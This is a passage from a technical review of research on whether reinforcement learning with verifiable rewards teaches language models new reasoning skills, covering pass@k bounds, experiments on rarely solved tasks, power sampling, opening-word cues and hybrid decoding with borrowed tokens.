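Other researchers disagree about how much memory explains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect of clipped training under random rewards mainly to changes in entropy (how spread out the model's token choices are). It reports no known overlap between its practice problems and Qwen's training data, but this doesn't rule out the memory explanation, which concerns the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports that explanation and identifies layers of the network that it says switch the model from reasoning to recall.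 It treats questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, so a question the model had learned to solve would also count as memorised.

### Small open models

Most of the evidence for the bound comes from open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, a large share of them Qwen models or derivatives. Researchers choose these models because they can download the version before RLVR, train it themselves and have enough compute to generate thousands of samples per problem. They can't do the same with closed models such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, whose base versions aren't public.

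Larger models may behave differently. When training samples only a small group of answers at a time, a problem that a 7-billion-parameter model solves once in 10,000 tries gives almost no signal. If a stronger base model solves the same problem once in 20 tries, a third of the groups give a signal. The length of training and the choice of problems matter too. Yue and colleagues used 2,000 practice problems and at most 450 steps in their controlled runs, and they leave open whether much longer training could take a model past its base version.

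## Training experiments on tasks the base model almost never solves

Many of the benchmarks in these comparisons leave reinforcement learning little to add at large k. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model, before reinforcement training, solved every AIME 2025 problem and 96% of OlympiadBench at least once in 8,192 tries, so training could add almost no newly solved problems there.

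Since 2025, several groups have instead trained models on tasks that the starting model almost never solves. To exceed the bound, the trained model has to solve in a few tries what the starting model can't solve in hundreds or thousands.

### Zero successes in k samples

Setting the chance of k failures in a row, (1 − p)^k, to 5% gives the highest success rate that such a run leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

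p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k.

A thousand failures are therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. The last column of the table gives the chance that a training group of 16 answers would contain at least one success if the true rate were the highest plausible one.

| Failures without a success | Highest plausible rate | Chance of a success in a group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | over 99% |
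| 64 | 4.6% | 53% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 31% |
| 512 | 0.6% | 9% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 16,384 | 0.02% | 0.3% |

A problem with no success in 128 samples could still give a training signal in nearly a third of its groups, though its true success rate may be far lower than this assumes. If a model fails every sample on a whole set of problems, the limit on its average success rate is tighter. For example, 128 failures on each of 100 problems make 12,800 failures, which puts the average below about 0.023%.

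*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) shows that the difference between rarely and never solving a problem matters in practice. It calls a problem hard if the base model's pass@512 is about zero, but it gets most of its correct solutions to such problems by sampling the same base model for longer. The base model could already produce these solutions, but too rarely for ordinary training to use them.

Length limits can also make a model's solve rate on a problem look like zero when it isn't, because an answer that runs out of tokens counts as a failure. *POPE* (2026) therefore allows its base model up to 32,000 tokens per answer when testing whether a problem is hard.

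### Long training with ProRL

ProRL (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on varied tasks for an unusually long time. It used GRPO with several changes meant to keep the model exploring. For example, a penalty kept the trained model close to a reference model, and ProRL periodically reset that reference model. ProRL argued that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling.

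Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's eight authors, then gave both versions up to 16,384 tries per question. On three Reasoning Gym tasks (transforming rows of digits, giving answers in a structured data format, and colouring graphs with 20 nodes), the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of tries they plotted. But the starting model's coverage rose with more tries on all three, so it could solve some of the questions.

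Part of the original gain may have come from formatting. The starting model often wrote digits without the required spaces or put its answer in the wrong data structure, while the trained model had learned the required format from training on Reasoning Gym. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and cleaned up the answers before grading, and the trained model still scored higher on the three tasks. ProRL's original scores came from a different procedure, which may have marked some of the starting model's correct answers as wrong.

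### Learning to compose known functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a task that can't have been in the model's training data. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing vowels or doubling every letter, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. The model has to predict the output without seeing the code.

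The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the functions one at a time. The model wrote worked answers with the definitions provided, and the researchers then trained it on the correct ones with the definitions removed. In the second stage, they trained it on problems that apply one function to the output of another. It made 16 attempts at each problem and was rewarded only when the final string was correct. The test problems combined functions that it had not been trained to combine. The table shows approximate accuracy in per cent.

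| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
| Imitating its own correct two-function answers | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on two functions | 64 | 27 |

The last model also reached about 15% with four functions. Practice at combining was necessary, and so, in this experiment, was reinforcement learning.

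The gain also changed the kind of mistake the model made. On three-function problems, more than half of the starting model's answers ignored the combination altogether, for instance by applying only one function. After reinforcement learning on two functions, such answers disappeared, and most of the remaining errors were slips in applying a single function. (Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the sorting.)

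On five-function problems, a model trained on one- and two-function problems led the base model by 4 points with one try and by about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues take the widening gap as clear evidence of a new skill, since the base model usually catches up. But a gap also widens whenever both success rates are well below 1/k, where k is the number of tries. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries and the trained one once in 1,000. The gap is 0.09 points at k = 1 and 54 points at k = 1,000, and it vanishes by k = 100,000. The result does refute the claim that the base model always catches up within about a thousand samples, which is the version of the bound that matters in practice.

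The starting model could already solve roughly 5% of three-function problems and 1% of four-function ones, and it had a high pass@k on two-function problems. The reward therefore had plenty of successes to reinforce on problems easier than the test problems.

When researchers remove this easy stage, the effect can disappear. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model practised on chains of three to five algebra problems through reinforcement learning. Although it could solve each problem separately, it improved on the chains only if its earlier supervised training had included two-problem chains. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), direct reinforcement learning on four-function string problems stayed below 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up on combinations brought the model to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 50% with half the token budget of the direct run.

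*Select and Improve* calls its result "in tension" with that of Yuan and colleagues. The two results may be compatible if learning depends on whether the model ever succeeds at the start of training. Llama solved some two-function problems and could learn from those successes, but the other model may never have solved a chain of three or more parts.

### Sudden success on DELTA

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks with no observed success. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. A program can remove a colour from the front, add one to the end, and route the robot according to what it finds. The researchers invented the puzzles and the programming language, which the prompt explains.

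In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a pass@128 of zero. After training on 742 of these puzzles, it solved nearly all of the 100 test puzzles.

The model learned nothing when only programs that passed every test earned a reward. When the reward was the share of tests passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled with almost no complete solutions. Training succeeded when it began with this partial credit and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, and then the success rate rose sharply towards 100%.

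Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term for sudden generalisation after long training with little visible progress. But the ability may have developed gradually, because each improvement produces more training signal, which speeds up the next. Each step sampled 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles. At a success rate of 0.1%, about three puzzles would get at least one successful program every four steps, compared with seven every step at 1%.

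The model could also learn the target family without partial credit if it trained first on simpler puzzles and then on puzzles about repeating patterns. It didn't learn the family when the pattern puzzles were replaced with equally difficult ones about comparing numbers. On a harder family, the rate of complete solutions stayed at zero even with partial credit.

### Shorter solutions in an invented grammar

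Nobody can be sure what a model pretrained on the internet has already learned, so Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small network from scratch on an invented grammar. Each of 20 letters can expand into one or more longer strings, and a contraction reverses an expansion, so if b can expand to dff, dff can contract to b. The network was first trained on long sequences of single expansions and contractions. It then had to contract a string to a target letter within 256 tokens. It received a reward only if its answer was correctly formatted and ended in the right letter.

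The pretrained network failed all 1,024 tries on each of the 32 hardest test problems, which came from two difficulty levels. After GRPO, it solved problems at those levels within 16 tries. It used "macros", single rewrites that replace several contractions. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the network can rewrite bae directly as a. The pretraining data contained no macros. The researchers knew the whole grammar, so they could check every rewrite and confirm that the macros were valid shortcuts rather than lucky errors.

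The zeros are largely due to the token limit, though. The hardest problems use the same rules as the easy ones, but their step-by-step solutions don't fit in 256 tokens. With a higher limit, the pretrained network might have solved some of them. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can build a shorter method that the network hadn't been using, but not that it can make an unsolvable problem solvable.

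A test with a real language model gave similar results. Qwen3-4B learned to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, and the researchers again set a limit too short for that method on the harder circuits. Before GRPO, the model rarely solved these circuits even with 1,024 tries. After GRPO, with 16 tries per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty. It also used one type of shortcut that training had never required and applied it correctly on seven of nine circuits.

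### Supplying the missing signal

*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) collected maths problems that a model had failed 64 times and found that training on them with GRPO brought little or no improvement. Rewriting the problems in easier formats helped. After the model trained on its correct answers to these versions, it also did better on the originals.

*INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of easier questions by training two copies of the same model together. One copy, the writer, produces questions and answers from textbook passages, and the other, the solver, practises on them. The writer earns a reward when a question pushes the solver's parameters in a direction that should improve its results on a small set of verified problems. If those problems are too hard to give a signal, the writer can begin with easier questions.

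Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy rose by more than 20% in relative terms on several benchmarks, including AIME and OlympiadBench. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the base model could already solve the newly solved problems with many tries. The writer's answers may also be wrong, since nothing checks them against the passage.

Other methods give the model part of the solution. According to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), Baidu adds partial solution outlines to hard training problems and reveals less of each outline as the model improves. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) mixes expert solutions with the model's own reasoning before reinforcement learning begins.

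A judge that scores individual steps can also provide a training signal. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used one to train a small Qwen model on problems it had solved no more than three times in eight attempts. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 1.9 points from 72.2%, though training with the answer key worked better at most difficulty levels.

We can learn more about the base model from some of these kinds of help than from others. An expert's outline may contain the idea the model lacked, and partial credit shows which failed attempts were closest. Practice on easier problems gives the model the least information about the hard ones, so a gain that follows it is the best evidence that the model assembled the solution itself. The composition and grammar experiments used this kind of practice.

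### Coverage of steps and of whole answers

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each step right 30% of the time when the previous ones are right. It will solve the whole problem about once in 170,000 tries, so a thousand samples will almost certainly contain no correct answer. On two-step problems of the same kind, it will succeed 9% of the time, and 78% of groups of 16 samples will contain a correct answer. If training on the two-step problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will solve the ten-step problem 35% of the time.

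In this example, the base model's samples often contained each step but almost never the whole answer. Coverage of steps would therefore have predicted success where pass@1,024 on whole answers would have predicted failure. The bound could then hold for steps even while trained models exceed it for whole answers. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that ProRL training may have made it easier for the model to combine operations it could already perform some of the time.

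Several results fit this explanation. Yuan and colleagues tested whether skill at combining string functions carries over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. On three-number puzzles, the skill raised accuracy from about 17% to 35% for a model that had learned the basics of Countdown, but a model without those basics failed completely. In DELTA, a model that had practised simulating single complications, such as gravity or a moving box, could write programs for several untrained combinations 60–70% of the time, but it stayed near zero on special cases that needed a new idea. *OMEGA* (2025) found almost no gain on maths problems that required a new strategy.

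But knowing the steps isn't enough, as the single-function training showed. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained two networks on data with about the same share of contractions, but consecutive contractions were rarer in one set. The network trained on that set was much worse at developing macros later. The structure of a solution matters too. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown learned to split a calculation into balanced halves before they learned long, lopsided chains. So coverage of steps has to include continuing correctly from a partial result.

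The steps also differ in difficulty. An accuracy of 64% on two functions suggests 80% per function, which would give 51% on three and 41% on four. Yuan and colleagues' model scored only about 27% and 15%. One likely reason is that some functions lengthen the string, which makes the next function harder to apply. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, accuracy on four-function problems was 61% when every function kept the string's length and 50% when functions could change it.

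The explanation also risks becoming empty. A base model gives every token some probability, so it covers every step of any answer if a step can be as small as one token. To predict the effect of training from the steps a base model covers, researchers must define those steps in advance, which is easy for string functions but much harder for a mathematical proof.

One could test the idea by giving the base model correct partial solutions and measuring how often it finds the next step. Multiplying these rates along a solution would give a forecast even for problems the model has never been observed to solve. If the forecast predicted which of these problems the model learns to solve in training, coverage of steps would be a better guide than pass@k to what training can achieve.

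### Consequences for the two readings

The composition experiments contradict the strong form of the latent-reasoning reading, in which pass@k at large k marks the boundary of what a model can reason about. They are consistent with a weaker form, in which the base model has the component skills and training teaches it to combine them. Under the weaker form, sampling is less useful as a test, because a model that fails a problem a thousand times may only need practice on easier versions to solve it.

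The gains on untrained combinations and longer chains are weaker evidence against the search reading than they seem. Under that reading, rewarding rare successes should teach a model little about new problems, but the rewarded successes on two-function problems weren't rare. DELTA is a better test because fewer than 1% of programs passed in the long stretch before the jump. What the model learned from the passing programs worked on new puzzles of the same family.

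A defender of the search reading can reply that training was itself a search. In those 450 steps, the model sampled about 346,000 programs, guided by a reward that researchers had chosen. That is a fair description of how the model acquired the skill but not of how it uses it, since after training it could solve a new puzzle without thousands of samples or a filter.

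## Experiments that change decoding instead of training

Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters, so it is hard to tell whether training added an ability or made the model use one it already had more often. Some researchers therefore leave the base model unchanged and change only how they select its tokens. If a small change of this kind recovers most of the gain from training, the base model probably had most of the ability already.

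This inference fails if the change to decoding brings in part of the solution. For example, starting the base model with half of a correct proof would also raise its score without training. Power sampling avoids this problem because it uses only the base model's own probabilities. A fixed opening word avoids it too, since the word is the same for every problem. But tokens borrowed from the trained model depend on the problem, so they can contain part of the solution.

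### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, draw answers from the base model's distribution raised to a power α:

p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α,

where p(x) is the base model's probability of writing the whole answer x, and the sum covers all possible answers. The best results came with α = 4. Sharpening by self-scoring trains a model towards a similar distribution, but power sampling leaves the parameters alone.

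Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it sharpens each token's distribution separately. In the earlier example, a model begins its answer with A 60% of the time, with ten equally likely endings, and with B 40% of the time, with only one. At a temperature of 0.5, it begins with A 69% of the time. Power sampling with α = 2 squares the probabilities of complete answers. The ten answers that begin with A get a total weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036, and the one that begins with B gets 0.4² = 0.16, so the model begins with B 82% of the time. Karan and Du think this helps with reasoning because a wrong step can look likely at first but leave only unlikely ways to continue.

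Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so they use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25. The program picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new version with probability

min(1, [p(new)^α · q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α · q(new | old)]),

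where q(new | old) is the chance that rewriting the old version produces the new one. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block. With enough attempts, the results would follow the power distribution exactly. With ten per block, the method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH-500.

Karan and Du compared power sampling with models trained by GRPO on MATH problems. The table gives the accuracy of a single final answer in per cent.

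| Model and benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

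On MATH-500, lowering the temperature alone produces more than 60% of each model's gain from power sampling. For the two Qwen models, power sampling closes 60% to 70% of the gap that remains between low-temperature sampling and GRPO. Its lead over GRPO on the HumanEval programming problems is weaker evidence, because GRPO had trained only on maths. The Phi model is a poor comparison, since GRPO barely improved it on maths and made it worse at programming.

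These experiments used no answer key or second model, so the results support the latent-reasoning interpretation. But power sampling is also a form of search, because it generates many partial answers and uses the base model's own probabilities to choose which ones to keep.

### Where power sampling fails

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) argues that search explains most of the gain. Two versions of a long passage can differ in probability by a factor of tens of thousands or more, and raising the probabilities to the fourth power widens the gap. The sampler therefore almost always keeps the more probable version, and it gets stuck long before its output follows the power distribution.

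*Power-SMC* (2026) is a faster sampler that develops many partial answers in parallel. A much cruder method writes 16 answers at once and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. On MATH-500, the cruder method raised the Qwen2.5-7B base model's score from 39.0% to 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone.

Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution closely. The Qwen base model collapsed into overly short answers, which tend to be more probable. The instruction-trained version improved to 78.4% on MATH-500, the best result of any method they tried on that model. Sampling the true power distribution is therefore not necessary for the gains and does not always help. The gains still come from the base model's own preferences, so this criticism barely weakens the latent-reasoning reading.

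In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used harder problems, the 120 from AIME 2022 to 2025, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on other competition problems, which raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%. They had first removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 test problems from the training problems.

Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling brought no gain over greedy decoding on AIME. On AIME 2025, power sampling scored 13.8% and greedy decoding 13.3%. On the three earlier years, power sampling and ordinary sampling both scored 10.0%, and greedy decoding scored 11.1%. The share of AIME answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, probably because repeated text is predictable and so has a high probability. On MATH-500, power sampling helped all three models tested, but it recovered only 18% to 27% of the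 gain from training. Part of the contrast with Karan and Du's results comes from the baseline, since Zhang and colleagues sampled from the base model at a temperature of 0.6, which already favors likely tokens.

*Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the best α differs between questions, depending on whether the model gives correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) finds that power sampling can raise the share of correct answers while raising the share of the most common wrong answer even more. For example, if the correct answer rises from 30% to 40% of samples and one wrong answer rises from 25% to 45%, a single sample is more often right, but a majority vote now picks the wrong answer.

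### The opening word

Forcing a base model to start with a particular word is a much simpler intervention. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, looked for openings of at most two tokens that improve reasoning. They took the 20 openings that a base model was most likely to write, used each one to sample 16 answers to each of 30 practice problems, and chose the opening whose final answers agreed most, which requires no answer key. They then used that opening for every test problem.

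For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the chosen opening was a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". It raised pass@1 on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised the MATH-500 score from 72% to 87%, about the level of its trained version. The same opening raised Qwen3-14B's score on AIME 2024 from 10% to 30%.

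Reinforcement learning itself made these openings more common, raising the probability of the chosen opening in Olmo from 14% to 65%. When Wang and colleagues forced the opening from the start of training, further training added little. Unlike the chosen opening, five pairs of random tokens did no better than no opening, giving Olmo scores between 27% and 42%.

The opening works because of the text that follows it in the training data. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data, which is used late in its initial training. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of this data and repeated that stage of training. The resulting model scored 37% on MATH-500 when its answers started with "Chicken", compared with 2% for a model trained on the unedited data.

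These results are strong evidence that the models had the ability before reinforcement learning, because an opening word that is the same for every problem can't guide them through a particular solution. But the models had already trained on worked reasoning, so the ability may have come from that rather than from ordinary web text. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B among those they tried.

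Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect on their AIME problems. Starting the response with "Alright" raised the base model's pass@1 from 10.00% to 13.23%, a rise equal to 35% of the gain from training. That percentage is uncertain because the base model's own score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run. The longer opening "Alright, I" gave only 11.61%.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Wang and colleagues used a larger Qwen model, allowed answers almost four times as long, and compared the model with a version trained on MATH. Zhang and colleagues trained on harder competition problems, which may have taught their model more than a good way to begin an answer. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

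### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

To find out where the rest of the gain comes from, Zhang and colleagues combined the two models in one decoder. At each step, the decoder compares the two models' most likely next tokens given the text so far. If these are the same, it samples the next token from the base model. If they differ, it uses the trained model's choice.

The hybrid took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model and recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval: 77.0% to 108.6%). The table compares it with the other interventions on the AIME problems, using 16 samples per problem.

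| Method | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 | 30.00 | 0% |
| Base model starting with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35.00 | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.74 | 36.67 | 51% |
| Hybrid | 18.44 | 43.33 | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.32 | 40.00 | 100% |

When the hybrid borrows a token, it also stops sampling at random at that position, which might help by itself. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues ran the version in the third row. They began every answer with "Alright", as the hybrid does, and used the same rule for finding disagreements, but inserted the base model's own most likely token. This recovered about half of the gain, though the trained model was still needed to find the positions. The hybrid scored 5.2 points more than the opening alone (95% interval 3.1 to 7.6).

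They also tried to imitate the trained model with fixed rules for inserting "Wait". The trained model writes the word 5.7 times per answer on average, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" whenever it began a new section after a formula lowered pass@1 to 4.48%. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. The word seems to help only when it comes at a point where there is something to check.

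Similar experiments suggest that the result isn't limited to one small model. On MATH-500, the hybrid recovered 89% of the gain for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) swapped tokens between base and trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B on AIME wherever their predictions differed by more than a threshold. Zhang and colleagues report that borrowing tokens this way also recovered most of the trained model's accuracy.

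*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) found that about 8% of tokens accounted for the main differences between the base model Qwen3-0.6B and a stronger reasoning model. These tokens came mostly early in the answer and often involved planning. When the stronger model chose single tokens at such points, the base model could outperform a reasoning model of its own size. This result is weaker evidence about the base model's ability, because the stronger model can contribute ideas that training would not have given the smaller one.

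### More problems solved, at a higher cost

With many samples, the hybrid solved more problems than the model it borrowed from.

| Method | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) | pass@128 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.26 | 31.02 | 52.50 | 61.64 |
| Trained model | 19.77 | 39.41 | 57.10 | 61.40 |
| Hybrid | 18.98 | 41.69 | 60.96 | 67.50 |

The base model catches up with the trained one at k = 256, as in earlier comparisons, but the hybrid stays ahead of both. It leads the trained model by 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model could be due to chance, because the interval, −0.3 to 10.7, includes zero. Zhang and colleagues also had the trained model write 92% of the answers and the base model the other 8%, a mixture that matched the hybrid's pass@1. It reached only 61.45% at k = 256, so the hybrid benefits from combining the models within each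 answer.

These comparisons go by the number of tries, but each try takes much more computation for the hybrid. It runs both models at every step and writes about 6,200 tokens per answer, compared with 3,200 for the base model. With the same computation, the base model could make nearly four times as many tries. Its score rose by 9 points when its tries doubled from 128 to 256, and it would match the hybrid's score if another doubling added about 6 points.

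Lucky guesses may also contribute, because the hybrid's answers were slightly more varied. It gave an average of 8.8 different final answers in 16 tries, compared with 8.0 for the trained model. Zhang and colleagues scored only the final answers in this comparison.

### Who makes the decisive choices

The base model wrote 96% of the hybrid's text, including nearly all the algebra and arithmetic, and needed help only at a few turning points. On the latent-reasoning reading, the hybrid's success with so little help shows that training changed very little. But knowing what to do at the turning points may be a large part of reasoning, as it is in chess. A chess player who receives a grandmaster's move at every critical moment may still choose most of the moves.

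The 96% is also less impressive than it sounds, because much of any text is predictable. Almost any competent model would finish a half-written word or formula in the same way. The remaining 4% is about 250 tokens per answer. The base model prefers a different token in each of these places, so it gives the chosen token a probability of at most 50% and would make all 250 choices by chance less than once in 2^250 tries.

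That number greatly overstates the help, because most of the borrowed tokens probably make no difference. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About three quarters of the replacements were ordinary rewordings, and many others changed only the formatting.

Some replacements contain part of the solution. About 2% were numbers, and in a geometry problem the trained model changed a length from 0 to 6. More often, the replacement expressed doubt. One AIME 2025 problem asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers that satisfy an equation. The solutions fall into two families, and the hybrid counted 51 pairs in one and 67 in the other, for a total of 118. The base model would have started a new section next, but the trained model replaced its token with "Wait". The hybrid then checked whether the families overlap, found one shared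 pair, and gave the correct answer of 117.

The base model wrote most of that check, so it could do the mathematics. On its own, it never answered 117 in 16 tries, while the trained model did in 15 of 16. This could mean that the base model had the latent reasoning ability and needed only a reminder to use it. But the reminder came when there was a mistake to find, and under the fixed rules, reminders at the wrong time did harm.

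*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) goes further towards the latent-reasoning reading, calling the effect of reinforcement learning "sparse policy selection, not capability learning". It reports that training mostly reranks tokens that the base model already favours. Its alternative method uses the base model's own answers and trains only at points where that model is uncertain. The method matches or beats reinforcement learning on maths with far less computation. If so, a base model can learn to make better choices without another model to imitate. It still has to learn them, however, and training that takes little computation can teach a model something new.

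Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's uncertainty predicts very well where training changed the next-token probabilities most, which suggests that it can identify the difficult choices. They then used a predictor based on this uncertainty to select positions, and applied power sampling only there to revise the base model's choices. This scored 9.84%, no better than ordinary sampling. In this experiment, preferring more probable text didn't lead to good choices at those positions, though another way of judging the model's alternatives might.
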